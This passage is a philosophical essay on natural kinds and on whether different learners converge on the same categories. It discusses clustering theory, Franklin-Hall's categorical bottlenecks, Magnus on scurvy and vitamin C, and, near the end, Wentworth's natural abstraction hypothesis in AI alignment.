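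The obvious remedy is to remove repeated properties. This is easy for "heavier than 1,000 grams" and "heavier than one kilogram", but harder for "has a wide wingspan", "has long flight feathers" and "casts a large shadow". Three properties that always occur together also form a perfect cluster, so a learner cannot tell from the correlations alone whether it has recorded one property under three names or three properties that a strong cause keeps together.

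Careful learners can have this problem too. An animal that can detect size by sight, hearing and touch receives the same information three times, and may well give it more weight than an animal with one sense would. Missing senses also matter. If a learner could detect only the fifth property and one of the four clustered properties, the hidden groups would score 0.16 and the fifth property 0.25.

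### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Suppose that learners have settled all this and agree on how unlike every pair of things is. They may still form different groups. Many clustering algorithms, which are procedures for finding groups without any examples of the right answer, start from a table of distances between things. In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proved that no rule for turning distances into groups can meet three demands that each look reasonable:

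- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same number, as a change of units does, leaves the groups as they were.
- Richness: for every possible way of dividing up the things, there are some distances that would lead the rule to it.
- Consistency: if things in the same group move closer together and things in different groups move further apart, the groups stay the same.

To prove this, suppose a rule meets all three demands. By richness, some set of distances makes the rule put everything into one group. Let m be the smallest of those distances. By consistency, the rule must also form a single group whenever every distance is m or less, because this only brings members of the group closer together. By richness again, some other set of distances makes the rule leave each thing on its own. Shrink all of those distances in proportion until none is greater than m. By scale invariance,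 the rule should still leave each thing on its own, but we have just shown that it must form one group.

Any actual rule therefore has to give something up. For example, a learner could group four ducks with beaks 40, 41, 44 and 52 millimetres long by repeatedly joining the two closest ducks or groups until a stopping rule applies.

A learner who stops at two groups will put the 52 millimetre beak on its own and the other three together. This rule lacks richness because it produces two groups from any data. A learner who refuses to join beaks across a gap of more than 2 millimetres gets three groups, because only the 40 and 41 millimetre beaks go together. In photographs at three times life size, the gap between those two would be 3 millimetres and no beaks would go together, so this rule breaks scale invariance.

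A third learner might join beaks only when the distance between them is at most a fifth of the greatest distance in the sample. The limit is then 2.4 millimetres, so only the beaks of 40 and 41 go together. But if the longest beak were 60 millimetres instead of 52, the limit would rise to 4 and the beak of 44 would join them. Lengthening one duck's beak would change how the other ducks are grouped, which violates consistency.

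These rules disagree most when clusters are loose, which limits the theorem's significance. If the four beaks measured 40, 41, 60 and 61 millimetres, all three learners would form the same two pairs. Later work also supports this view. In 2018 Vincent Cohen-Addad and colleagues required consistency only where the right number of groups stays the same, and showed that some rules meet the revised demands. For well-separated data, these include the popular algorithm k-means, which starts from a chosen number of groups, k, assigns each thing to the nearest group average, recalculates the averages and repeats. So when clusters are tight, learners who start from the same distances can use different rules and still form the same groups.

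### Can clustering algorithms find natural kinds?

The philosophers David Watson and Tom Sterkenburg disagreed about this in 2023. Watson claimed that people come to recognise natural kinds by means of clustering algorithms, "or something very much like them". He did not equate natural kinds with whatever such algorithms would find, because some kinds might be impossible for any computation to find. He also accepted that groupings at different levels of detail can correctly answer different questions, so an algorithm that divides a pond's birds into ducks and geese need not conflict with one that divides the ducks further.

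Mollema (2024), in *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds*, describes the exchange that followed. Sterkenburg objected that someone has to choose a measure of distance before clustering can start, and that this choice determines whether the algorithm finds natural kinds. He added that clustering has no clear criterion of success, citing Kleinberg's theorem.

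Watson (2023), in *Reply to Tom Sterkenburg's Commentary*, answered that choosing a distance is part of the algorithm. He argued that the notion of an algorithm would be empty without any such choices, and that algorithms that learn from labelled examples also depend on them. Researchers can judge a grouping by whether it is stable, meaning that it comes back when they repeat the analysis on other samples, and whether it generalises to new cases. Watson's restated claim is that clustering algorithms, or something very like them, are essential to any effort to identify natural kinds.

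Categories can be stable even when the distance measure is faulty. A learner who listed the fifth property three times would get the same two categories from every new sample and could sort every new thing into one of them. Repeating the analysis would not reveal the fault.

A better check uses a property that the learner kept off its list. Suppose a sixth property depends on the hidden cause as the first four do. Someone who knows a thing's hidden group can guess the sixth property correctly nine times in ten, but someone who knows only the fifth property will be right half the time. Similarly, medical researchers looking for subtypes of cancer group tumours by molecular measurements, then check whether patients in different groups survive for different lengths of time. This goes a good way towards answering Sterkenburg, because the algorithm's result can fail such a test. It does not remove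 the choice altogether, since researchers who tested against different outcomes could prefer different categories.

Mollema thinks Sterkenburg was too severe, because an algorithm need not be ideal to help people approximate natural kinds. But he also rejects Watson's comparison with human thought, because people did not arrive at the word "water" by grouping samples of H2O, and they apply it to fluids that contain much besides H2O. He thinks we should say that people find kinds by something like clustering, but drop the word "natural". This seems too strong. Everyday and chemical uses of "water" differ on tea and sewage but agree on rain and rivers, and someone with only the everyday category can predict how rain will behave in a frost.

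### What does a successful classifier show?

Clustering algorithms receive no labels, whereas a supervised classifier learns from examples that people have already sorted and then sorts new ones the same way. Neuroscientists who disagree about whether there are male and female types of brain have drawn opposite conclusions from the success of supervised classifiers.

According to Mind Hacks (2017), the neuroscientist Daphna Joel and her colleagues argued in 2015 that male and female brains are distinct types only if some features overlap very little between the sexes and each brain has only male or only female features. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that the researchers used more than 1,400 scans, picked the ten regions that differed most in size between men and women, and labelled each region of each brain male-typical, female-typical or intermediate. Most brains were mosaics of male-typical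 and female-typical regions, and Joel concluded that brains do not fall into two classes. Critics, including Chekroud, Ward and colleagues (2016) in *Patterns in the human brain mosaic discriminate males from females*, replied that programs can predict a person's sex from a scan with 80 to 90 per cent accuracy.

In *Natural Kinds and Machine Learning* (2026), the philosopher Zina Ward argues that both sides make implausible assumptions about what a kind is. She uses cluster theories such as Boyd's to argue that male and female brains are not natural kinds, and she warns against confusing supervised classification with scientific classification.

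Some arithmetic supports her complaint against both sides. Joel's demand for consistency would exclude very good clusters. If members of a group each had ten properties, independently and with probability 0.9, only about 35 in 100 would have all ten. Most would be mosaics, but knowing that something belonged to the group would still let a learner predict each property correctly 90% of the time. Boyd's account allows for such exceptions, so finding mosaics does not by itself settle whether a group is a natural kind.

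A learner can sort cases accurately into groups that support only weak induction. If 25 features each occur in 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other, and are otherwise unrelated, a program that goes by the majority of the features will assign about 85 per cent of cases to the right group. But someone who knows the group can predict a given feature only 60 per cent of the time, and seeing one feature raises the chance of another only from 50 per cent to 52. Induction from a category needs the label to be informative about individual features, and here it is only weakly informative, even though the features together are good evidence for the label.

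In this example, with 25 features, dividing cases into the two groups gives a category utility of 0.25, slightly less than the 0.26 from dividing them by any single feature. With 100 features of the same sort, the groups score 1.00 and a single feature scores 0.29, but the groups still predict no single feature more than 60 per cent of the time. The higher score might impress someone who follows Mill in counting shared properties, but someone who wants to know what to expect of the next case would have little reason to be impressed.

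A supervised program is also not an independent learner. People told it which two groups to look for, so its success shows only that the data contain some information that distinguishes them. If two hospitals used different scanners, a program might learn to tell which hospital had made each scan, but that would not show that there were two kinds of brain. *Because the machine can discriminate* (2023) describes how machine learning supplied a "truly categorical" method to researchers who already thought of male and female brains as distinct categories.

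The trace may also differ between datasets. Lockhart, Fuentes and colleagues (2025), in *Not so binary or generalizable*, found that a widely publicised classifier misclassified the sex of 18 per cent of participants, matching the average for the previous twelve years, and that its higher reported accuracy did not hold for people outside the original sample. Ward allows that some methods that work without labels might help identify natural kinds if researchers use them cautiously.

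### Are natural concepts convex?

Peter Gärdenfors judges categories by their shape rather than by how well they predict. He represents things as points in a space whose dimensions are qualities, so that similar things lie close together. Colours, for instance, vary in hue, which runs in a circle, and in saturation and brightness. A concept is a region of the space, and Gärdenfors holds that only convex regions, which contain every point between any two of their members, are natural.

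Green passes this test, but grue fails it once we add time as a dimension. A green thing examined before t and a blue thing first examined afterwards are both grue, but a turquoise thing examined around t lies between them and is not grue. Convexity would also make learning easier. If the soil pH values that suit a plant form a convex region, a gardener who knows that the plant thrives at pH 5.5 and pH 6.5 can expect it to thrive at pH 6.

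A learner can also easily form convex categories when the data contain no clusters. If it stores a typical example of each category and assigns each new thing to the nearest one, measuring distance in a straight line, the resulting regions are always convex. The k-means algorithm works this way, so it will divide even a smooth, featureless spread of points into convex groups. The convex shape of a learner's categories is therefore no evidence that the learner has found a cluster.

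In 2019 Igor Douven and Gärdenfors added principles of good design, proposing that natural concepts are those that would best serve creatures with limited memory and attention, who need their concepts to be informative without being too numerous or hard to learn. Different sets of concepts may meet this standard equally well. Suppose hue were a perfectly even circle and two learners each divided it into four equal parts, with one learner's boundaries halfway between the other's. Both divisions would be optimal, but the learners would agree about only half the hues, however they matched up their words. Douven replies that the optimal divisions are a very small subset of the possible ones. People's actual colour space is also lopsided, which may reduce the number further.

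Scholz and Vosgerau object that the criterion does not separate concepts that match the world from concepts that merely suit the mind. The concept of an orc is probably as compact and easy to learn as that of a tiger, so orcs would count as a natural kind. The criterion also works best for concepts close to perception, such as colours, tastes and sounds, and it is hard to say what the dimensions of an abstract scientific concept would be. Scholz and Vosgerau distinguish the problem of abundance, how to pick out a small set of usable concepts from the countless possible ones, from the problem of objectivity, how to make sure that those concepts match real divisions. They think convexity solves the first problem well but does not address the second.

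They also doubt that Gärdenfors can use evolution to fill the gap, for the reasons they give against relying on evolutionary success in general. Which concepts are convex also depends on the space. Gärdenfors asked in 1990 whether people could make their favourite properties natural by choosing a suitable space. If we replace the dimension that runs from green to blue with one that runs from grue to bleen, then green, rather than grue, breaks apart at t. Scorzato's point about instruments gives some reason to reject the grue-bleen dimension, but a similarity space by itself does not.

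Scholz and Vosgerau suggest adding an account of how learners act on the world, which Vosgerau calls ecological empiricism. Learners notice stable connections between what they do and what they then sense. Some of these connections depend on custom, as when people eat spaghetti with a fork and spoon, while others depend much more on the world, as when nobody can carry a long rod sideways through a narrower opening. On this view, scientific measurement is a refined way of acting, designed to find the connections that depend least on who is measuring.

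Acting also helps with the property that the learner listed three times. By interfering, a learner may be able to tell one property with several names from several properties with a common cause, which it could not do by watching alone. Trimming a duck's flight feathers shortens its wings without changing the colour of its head, so wing length and head colour are different properties even if they always went together before. But nobody can change a duck's weight in grams without changing its weight in ounces. Where interference is impossible, comparison with other things can sometimes distinguish properties instead. Nobody can change an electron's mass, but muons have the same charge as electrons and about 207 times the mass, so physicists know that mass and charge are different properties.

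## If categories depend on interests, which ones would different inquirers share?

Learners who can detect the same properties may still want to predict different things. A toxicologist may group sodium cyanide with potassium cyanide while a colleague who knows the same chemistry groups it with table salt, and both are right. Some philosophers conclude from cases like this that calling a category natural adds nothing. Others think certain categories suit so many interests that inquirers with quite different aims would all form them.

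### The case against "natural"

Nelson Goodman, who invented the predicate "grue", preferred the term "relevant kinds" to "natural kinds". In a blog post, *On natural and relevant kinds* (2020), Magnus quotes Goodman's two reasons from *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978). Goodman thought "natural" was a poor word for musical works, psychological experiments and types of machine. It also suggested to him that some kinds have absolute priority, whereas he thought that kinds are habitual, traditional or devised for a new purpose. This fits his answer to the grue problem, which allows peoples with different histories to reasonably project different predicates.

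Ian Hacking complained in 2007 that philosophers use "natural kind" in incompatible ways, each reserving it for the classifications they most admire. Ludwig argues in *Letting go of "Natural Kind"* (2017) that theories published since then support Hacking. Slater's stable clusters and Khalidi's nodes in causal networks each give a real reason why some categories are not arbitrary, but they pick out different sets of categories. Ludwig uses the varied ways peoples classify plants and animals to argue that we learn nothing by asking which set deserves the name "natural kind".

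We can still ask which categories inquirers would share without calling any of them natural. But Magnus (2023), in *Scurvy and the Ontology of Natural Kinds*, replies to Goodman that we need some word to distinguish the categories we could drop at will from those we need to make sense of things.

According to Franklin-Hall, in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks* (2015), one version of Philip Kitcher's pragmatism is that natural kinds match the categories that would best serve the purposes our community would endorse after an informed democratic discussion. She imagines people so clever that our present classification of particles would make it easy for anyone to build terrible weapons. If practical purposes count, another classification would then be better, and the kinds of physics would be different. The example may show that people should keep some categories secret, but it does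 not show that other categories would predict equally well, because the present classification is dangerous only if particles behave as it leads physicists to expect.

John Dupré accepts that kinds are real but denies that any one way of sorting things is privileged, a view he calls promiscuous realism. In *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, Chakravartty discusses Dupré's example of people who count whales as fish. If the category supports the predictions that fishermen need, it is arguably a genuine kind, even though zoologists classify whales as mammals.

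Critics have called this relativism, and George Reisch argued that it would put creationism on the same footing as evolutionary biology. Magnus (2012), in *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*, replies that Dupré can exclude creationist categories because they do not help anyone predict or explain what organisms are like. Some cooking categories do help with prediction and explanation. The food writer Alton Brown classifies baked goods by how the cook mixes them. In muffins, pancakes and soda bread, baking soda reacts with acid to make the bubbles, while in scones and pie crust, bits of solid fat melt and leave bubbles behind. Brown made bad cheesecakes until he began to treat cheesecake as a custard pie. These categories are useful to other bakers but not to chemists.

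### What conventionalists deny

A conventionalist, as Chakravartty defines the term, holds that a category is a kind because people recognise it as one. Conventionalists disagree about how much else people contribute. Some think a world exists apart from us but that we cannot describe it as it is in itself, while others find the idea of such a world incoherent. Still others are conventionalists only about kinds and accept that individual things, their properties and their causal relations exist whatever anyone thinks.

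Richard Rorty, whom Magnus discusses, wrote that the line between a giraffe and the surrounding air is clear enough to a human hunting for meat, but not to an ant or amoeba that could use language. But temperature, moisture, chemical composition and many other things change at the giraffe's skin, so an ant that measured any of them would find much the same line, though Rorty may be right that it would have no word for giraffes.

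Selective conventionalism is much easier to defend. Some hikers in the White Mountains of New Hampshire count a summit as a peak only if it rises two hundred feet above any ridge that connects it to another peak. Sam Page concludes that the existence of peaks depends on our conventions. Hikers who required three hundred feet would have a shorter list, and neither group would have made a mistake. But with the same map, each group could work out the other's list, because the heights don't depend on the convention either group uses.

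Conventionalism also has to allow for progress. If choosing categories were like choosing which side of the road to drive on, chemists who adopted Mendeleev's periodic table would have changed their categories without improving them. Franklin-Hall thinks that most views on which kinds depend partly on us can account for progress. Physicians once recognised hysteria as a disease because they believed that childlessness caused delusions, insomnia and shortness of breath in women. They were wrong about the causes, so dropping the category was progress even if people's purposes help to determine which categories are natural. Only someone who says that natural kinds are whatever people believe them to be has to deny that anyone was ever mistaken about them.

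### Priorities and the chemical elements

Franklin-Hall gives the sceptics a more careful premise, which she calls the category influence hypothesis. She claims that the categories of science depend on contingent features of scientists as well as on the world. She concentrates on scientists' priorities, meaning the patterns they want to predict and explain. Things differ in some of their features, so anyone who groups several into one kind has to count certain features and ignore others. What an inquirer wants to explain largely determines which features count.

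Her main example comes from Robin Hendry. Chemists define an element by its atomic number, the number of protons in the nucleus, which largely determines how its atoms combine with others. Hendry suggests that if early chemists had cared more about the speed of reactions, they might have classified elements by atomic weight as well. Deuterium, for instance, has one proton, like ordinary hydrogen, but weighs about twice as much. A reaction that breaks a bond to ordinary hydrogen can run several times faster than the same reaction with deuterium.

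These imagined chemists would disagree with ours less than it seems. They could recover our elements by ignoring weight. They would also rarely need their finer categories, because the isotopes of most elements differ in weight by only a few per cent and react at nearly the same rate.

Inquirers with other priorities would form categories that cut across ours. Franklin-Hall imagines scientists who care only about how materials behave in a centrifuge and therefore classify them by density. They would group gold with tungsten, which has almost the same density. Scientists who wanted to explain whatever dissolves in water or reacts with oxygen would have categories we could hardly describe.

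Hendry did not conclude that the elements are conventional. Magnus reports that Hendry held that nuclear charge was a real property before chemists knew about it, and that other patterns in nature that might interest other communities are irrelevant to the elements as chemists actually named them. Those communities might not have developed anything like modern chemistry.

### Would our categories match nature's by luck?

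Franklin-Hall uses the influence of priorities to argue against realism. Philosophers usually identify natural kinds by looking at the categories of successful sciences. Scientists with other priorities would have had other categories, yet the realist says the natural kinds would have been the same. It then seems to be luck that our priorities led us to the right ones. She calls this the coordination challenge. It follows Sharon Street's argument against moral realists, who have to explain why values shaped by evolution would match moral truths that are independent of us.

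Success may not correct bad priorities the way it corrects bad theories, though a realist might reply that it does. Suppose one scientist wants to account for every detail of every animal, and another cares only about the coarsest patterns. The first may give each animal its own category, while the second uses categories much broader than ours. Both succeed by their own standards, so neither has any way to discover that their priorities were wrong.

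Alternatively, whatever determines the natural kinds might also determine our priorities. Franklin-Hall finds this incredible, because our priorities depend on our curiosity, our practical needs and the patterns we happen to see as unified. The universe would need an extraordinarily intricate structure to make all of these lead to the right kinds.

Realists could also appeal to the correct theory of natural kinds instead of relying on the categories of science. But philosophers' priorities influence their theories too. She suggests that Boyd's theory is popular among philosophers of biology because they want species to be natural kinds and know that species have no strict essences.

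The challenge is serious for a realist who thinks nature has only one or a few correct classifications, but much weaker against a realist who accepts many. Magnus compares our interests to a driver's preferences at a motorway interchange, which determine the road he takes but do not make the other roads any less real. Chakravartty calls this "filtering", because our interests select among kinds that already exist. If every interest that leads to successful prediction also leads to some real kind, it is not a matter of luck that our interests led us to real kinds.

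Chakravartty thinks this realist still has to say which successful categories match kinds in the world. If the realist includes only those that are scientific, important or especially informative, human preferences determine the list and the view becomes conventionalism. If the realist includes every successful category, the list will contain money, which exists only because people think of it as money, whereas realists' kinds are supposed to exist whether or not anyone thinks they do.

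The objection about money is weaker than the objection about preferences. As Franklin-Hall points out, a realist about kinds can allow that the members of a kind depend on minds, as long as the facts about which groups form kinds do not. A realist can therefore accept a very long list of kinds, but realism then gives us little reason to expect inquirers to agree. If there is a real kind for every interest, two inquirers could each find many real kinds and have none in common.

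### Categorical bottlenecks

To work out which categories inquirers would share, we need to know how much their aims can differ before their categories differ too. Franklin-Hall includes this in her definition of a natural kind, after rejecting two simpler ones.

On the simple pragmatist view, natural kinds are the categories that best serve our aims, whatever those are. This gives sensible results for the aims people actually have. Species count as natural kinds because they are useful to birdwatchers and epidemiologists, but the things that someone has brought within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, Jerry Fodor's example, do not. But suppose that people cared only about picking out three particular ceiling fans and a certain geranium. The view would then imply that the world contains two natural kinds, one with those four members and one with everything else. She considers this absurd.

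The simple epistemic view counts only the aims of prediction, explanation and accurate description. Franklin-Hall attributes versions of it to Boyd and Magnus. On this view, people with very odd practical aims could still have the same natural kinds as everyone else. The kinds would also not change with every shift in scientific curiosity, because of two facts about our universe.

Features cluster, so inquirers who care about different features often care about different parts of the same cluster. In the four-property model, a hidden cause gives each property probability 0.9 in one group and 0.1 in the other. Suppose a learner wants to predict only the first and second properties and can sort things into only two groups. If she sorts by the first property, she will always be right about it and will be right about the second 82 per cent of the time, for an average of 91 per cent. If she sorts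 by the hidden cause, she will be right about each 90 per cent of the time.

| How things are grouped | Average success for a learner predicting the first and second properties | For a learner predicting the third and fourth | For a learner predicting all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the first property | 91% | 82% | 86.5% |
| By the third property | 82% | 91% | 86.5% |
| By the hidden cause | 90% | 90% | 90% |
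| By an unrelated fifth property | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Each of the two learners with narrow aims does slightly better with her own category, but that category is worse for the other. Sorting by the hidden cause is nearly best for both, and it serves the learner with broad aims better than sorting by any one property.

The other fact is what Franklin-Hall calls the universe's "multi-use" architecture. Neurons in a snail's ganglia and a seal's cerebellum differ in countless ways, but both are disposed to release neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between them, when exposed to neurotransmitters. Many abilities of many animals depend on this disposition, so a scientist who studies how snails withdraw into their shells and one who studies how seals keep their balance will both need the category of neurons. Neurons do not have to share a large cluster of properties, because one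 disposition is enough if many different systems use it. But the scientists need the category only if they want to explain these abilities in terms of parts. Someone content to use the force of her tap to predict when a snail will withdraw could do without the category.

Franklin-Hall admits that these two facts do not guarantee agreement. Some features of the immune system vary greatly within a species. For example, a person with type A blood is more like a chimpanzee with type A blood, in blood group, than like a person with type O. Tooth wear can depend on an animal's surroundings, so its teeth may be worn more like those of another species nearby than those of its own species elsewhere. Inquirers who cared only about the effects of immune types or tooth wear would have good reason to sort animals differently, and on the simple epistemic view they would have different natural kinds.

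She thinks natural kinds should depend less than this on which questions people happen to ask. She therefore defines them as the categories that serve both actual inquirers and most "neighbouring agents" well. Neighbouring agents are possible inquirers whose aims of understanding and mental capacities differ somewhat from ours. She pictures all possible inquirers in a space, with similar ones close together. Someone who shares all our aims but ignores the behaviour of wombats is close to us, and someone who wants to know only the relative speeds of animals is further away. A natural kind is a bottleneck because inquirers from many starting points arrive at it, as the liquid in a bottle flows to the neck. It does not have to be the best category for each of them. Sorting by the hidden cause in the table is a good example.

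The definition excludes constellations. Our constellations help navigators, but other navigators could have divided the sky differently and would find their own divisions easier to use. Franklin-Hall also points out that some neighbouring inquirers are our own descendants, whose questions will differ slightly from ours. Since developing a classification takes a great deal of work, she thinks it is better to develop one that will suit them too.

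### Who counts as a neighbour?

Franklin-Hall thinks we can judge intuitively how far apart inquirers are, as we can see that an ellipse is more like a circle than like a square. She accepts that people, not nature, determine both the structure of this space of inquirers and how close inquirers must be to count as neighbours.

Whether species count as natural kinds can depend on which inquirers the neighbourhood includes. Suppose that animals have twenty features worth studying, of which sixteen vary with species and four, such as immune type and tooth wear, do not. Each inquirer cares about three features, and species serve her well if at least two of the three vary with species. If we count every choice of three features equally, species serve about 91 per cent of inquirers. Now suppose we widen the neighbourhood until half its members care only about the four features that do not vary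 with species. Species then serve about 46 per cent of inquirers and are no longer natural kinds, even though the animals have not changed.

The neighbourhood is also centred on us. A category has to serve actual inquirers as well as their neighbours, so a community that cared only about tooth wear could apply the same definition and arrive at different natural kinds. Communities with similar interests will have mostly the same neighbours and therefore mostly the same kinds, but the definition doesn't guarantee any shared kinds between communities with very different interests.

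The choice of threshold has little effect on the best cases, which weakens the sceptical conclusion that kinds are conventional. Gold, for example, would count as natural at any threshold, because its samples share so many properties that the category would serve inquirers with almost any interest in materials. The threshold matters most for categories that are useful for some purposes and not for others.

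### Does grue come back?

The argument from clustering assumes that inquirers recognise the same features. Franklin-Hall officially takes no position on whether nature or human habit favours green over grue. She assumes that some features are objectively privileged because she wants to argue from premises that most realists about kinds accept. In a note, she concedes that clustering is most apparent when we consider only the features that scientists use and leave out highly disjunctive ones, and that this restriction is notoriously difficult to justify.

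Explaining learners' agreement by bottlenecks therefore still leaves the grue problem. In the four-property model, learners who recoded different properties found equally tight clusters but disagreed about what they would see after t. These learners have very similar aims, because they all want to predict the same properties, but they start with different features. If we treat that difference as small, our neighbourhood will include learners who share our record of success but disagree with us about the future. If we treat it as large, we exclude them by choosing where to draw the boundary.

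Franklin-Hall has a reason why sceptics cannot simply turn her coordination challenge against features. The challenge relies on causal claims, such as the claim that priorities influence categories. Causal facts seem to depend on which features things have, so a sceptic who denied that features are independent of us would undermine the argument's own premise. This may well block the sceptic's argument, but it does not explain why learners start with green. To explain that, we still need something like Shoemaker's account of properties.

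### Could inquirers do without the category?

Magnus asks whether inquirers could have succeeded without a category, not how many of them would find it useful. His initial, strict definition has two conditions. A category is a natural kind for a domain of inquiry if it belongs to a classification that lets inquirers predict and explain things in that domain, and if no classification without it would do so. Without the second condition, unicorns would count as a natural kind if we added them to the categories of a successful science, because the science would still succeed. The second condition also rules out categories in domains where success is too easy. For example, nearly any way of dividing up the possibilities for an afternoon in San Diego will lead to a pleasant one, so no particular category is needed.

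If a category is indispensable in a domain, every community that succeeds in that domain must have it. This is a stronger guarantee than Franklin-Hall offers, but perhaps few categories are indispensable. The two farmers who divided up their cattle differently can both manage a herd, so neither "male" nor "bull" is indispensable. They need only the distinctions that both vocabularies can express. Magnus expects that several classifications will often succeed, so he weakens the condition and counts a kind as natural to the degree that inquirers do worse without it. Inquirers who met this condition might have different categories that they could translate into one another's.

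Magnus's test also rules out some agreement that isn't evidence about the world. In the 1990s, American dog breeders argued over whether the American Kennel Club should set a standard for how border collies ought to look. Opponents wanted to breed the dogs for herding. Each side could make its own category successful by breeding dogs to fit it. He calls such kinds fungible, because the breeders could exchange one for another by changing the dogs. Two clubs that agreed on what a border collie is would only be agreeing on how to breed them.

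In Magnus's account, interests influence the choice of domain. A biologist studying a cow needs to know about its diet and metabolism, while an engineer who wants to throw it from a siege engine needs to know its mass. When Hendry's imagined chemists adopt other categories, Magnus can say they have succeeded at something other than chemistry. This protects the claim that successful chemists would agree, but it does so by limiting who counts as a chemist, much as the threshold limits who counts as a neighbour.

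Magnus argues, however, that sciences with overlapping subjects eventually have to fit together, so molecular biologists have to respect the categories of chemistry where the two subjects meet. Similarly, scientists who classified materials by density would group gold with tungsten, but they would have a reason to separate the two if they ever wanted to melt their samples, because gold melts at about 1,060 degrees Celsius and tungsten at about 3,400. Inquirers with narrow aims can therefore keep unusual categories, but this gets harder as their aims broaden.

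### Limes and vitamin C

The categories inquirers need can depend as much on their bodies as on their curiosity. Magnus discusses scurvy, which people develop when their food lacks vitamin C. Most animals that need vitamin C make their own, and primates, guinea pigs and fruit-eating bats are rare exceptions. Inquirers who made their own would have no reason to recognise vitamin C when studying their own nutrition, although their chemists might well identify the molecule, ascorbic acid. They would need the category to study us, and even to write a history of the Napoleonic Wars, since the British navy's daily ration of lemon juice helped it to win at Trafalgar.

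Olivier Lemeire objects that constraint by the world cannot be what makes a kind natural, since the world constrains practical success too. Magnus replies that isolated practical success can be superficial, and the history of scurvy is an example. In 1747 James Lind tried six treatments on twelve sailors with scurvy, and the two who ate oranges and lemons did best. But Lind thought that moist air was the main cause. In 1860 the Royal Navy changed to West Indian limes, which contained much less vitamin C, and preparation and storage removed most of what there was. Nobody noticed at first, because faster ships usually had fresh food. Early in the twentieth century, scurvy struck Robert Falcon Scott's Antarctic expeditions, at a time when most doctors blamed spoiled food. Two peoples who both discovered that citrus cures scurvy might therefore share a category while their fruit still worked,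 but each could lose it at a different time, though this would be less likely if they had found the cause.

### Was Boyd a realist?

Magnus thinks that he, Boyd and Franklin-Hall broadly agree that natural kinds are both the categories especially fit for inquiry and structures in the world that constrain inquirers. Franklin-Hall classes Magnus and Boyd as anti-realists, though both call themselves realists. She thinks a realist theory must define natural kinds without mentioning us, and its truth must not depend on us. Boyd's theory fails this test if it says that natural kinds are the categories that fit our projects to the causal structure of the world, because there would have been different kinds if our projects had been different.

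According to Magnus, Boyd compared a natural kind to a law that two legislative houses must approve, with human interest and ingenuity as one house and the causal structure of the world as the other. It follows that oxygen was not a natural kind until chemists had a term for it, although people had always breathed it. Magnus would say that oxygen was a natural kind for chemistry all along, but he thinks the difference is mostly one of wording. His more serious objection is that Boyd does not require a category to be indispensable. A farmer on Boyowa Island can time planting by watching for certain constellations, so the constellations seem to qualify as natural kinds for Boyd, though other groupings of the same stars would have worked equally well.

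Whether we call Boyd a realist makes little difference to which categories learners will share. He held that human practices affect the world's causal relations only by causing things, as when people breed dogs. If that is right, two communities with similar projects have reason to form similar categories, and two with different projects may not. We can expect the same pattern if, as Chakravartty argues, Boyd was a conventionalist about kinds and a realist about causes.

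### Does the definition explain the agreement?

If natural kinds are by definition the categories that neighbouring inquirers would share, we cannot explain why inquirers share a category by saying that it is a natural kind. That would be circular, just as it was circular to explain why learners project "green" by saying that it is projectible. Franklin-Hall instead says that our universe has categorical bottlenecks partly because of its causal structure, and that not every universe would have them. In a universe where no features clustered and no parts had several uses, her definition would still make sense, but probably nothing would satisfy it.

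We also have to start from clusters to find the bottlenecks. We can't ask possible inquirers which categories they use, so we have to look at which features go together and work out whom a category would serve. The definition is still useful because it sets a higher standard than clustering does. A tight cluster may interest almost nobody, and then inquirers with other aims have no reason to agree on it.

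C. S. Peirce used agreement much more boldly, holding that the truth is the opinion that all who investigate are fated to reach in the end, and that the real is what this opinion represents. Magnus objects that there may be more to discover than inquirers could ever reach. Extending a comparison by Paul Churchland, he imagines a community whose discoveries are like the positive whole numbers, each depending on the one before, so that it could continue for ever without reaching a negative number. Another community that set out in the opposite direction would learn just as much, and the two would never make the same discovery. Franklin-Hall's definition is safer than Peirce's because it requires agreement only among neighbouring inquirers. Those who start much further apart will come to share categories only if the features they first notice belong to the same clusters, or if their aims broaden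 enough to converge.

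## Can agreement between learners be proved?

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have a practical reason to ask whether learners share categories. If an AI system sorts the world in ways people can't recognise, it is hard to tell the system what matters or to check what it has understood. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has argued for several years that many kinds of mind will learn much the same concepts. He and David Lorell have proved a theorem about when we can work out one learner's concepts from another's.

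### The natural abstraction hypothesis

An abstraction, in Wentworth's sense, is a summary that leaves out most of a system's detail but keeps what is useful for prediction. A spinning gear contains a huge number of atoms, but an engineer can predict most of what it will do from its mass, position, speed and temperature. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), which argues against Wentworth, states his natural abstraction hypothesis as the claim that some such summaries are natural, because we should expect a wide variety of cognitive systems to converge on them.

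*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) reports that Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three parts: the world allows good summaries, many kinds of mind learn the same ones, and people's everyday concepts are among them. This is close to the convergence argument. Good summaries take the place of clusters and their causes, and the other two parts match steps 4 and 5. The review compares the hypothesis to the view that natural kinds exist, but adds that cars are probably as natural an abstraction as trees.

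Wentworth expects agreement mainly because most details have no predictable effect far away. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise soon swamps the effects of those small movements. An owl watching the same cat can ignore the hairs for the same reason.

Wentworth's "telephone theorem" applies to chains in which each stage depends only on the one before. Information about the start can never increase along such a chain, so the amount that survives must level off. Suppose people pass a yes-or-no message along a line and each has a 1 per cent chance of reversing it. The tenth person has the right message about 91 per cent of the time, but the hundredth only about 57 per cent, which is little better than guessing. Wentworth concluded that in the long run information is either perfectly conserved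 or completely lost.

Chan, Lang and Jenner object that most useful abstractions matter at moderate distances, which the theorem does not cover. A gear's speed is important to someone standing beside it, but noise would wipe out any information about that speed long before it reached another galaxy. The tenth person in the line has useful information even though it will eventually be lost.

### Mediation and redundancy

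Later work by Wentworth and Lorell avoids the need for infinite distances. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same odds on any bet about what they will observe. Alice models a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts them with a complicated neural network. The bias is a latent variable in Alice's model, meaning she uses it to explain her observations but does not observe it directly, and Bob's model may contain nothing that looks like it.

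Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. Their answer depends on two conditions relating Alice's variable, L, to two parts of the world, X1 and X2.

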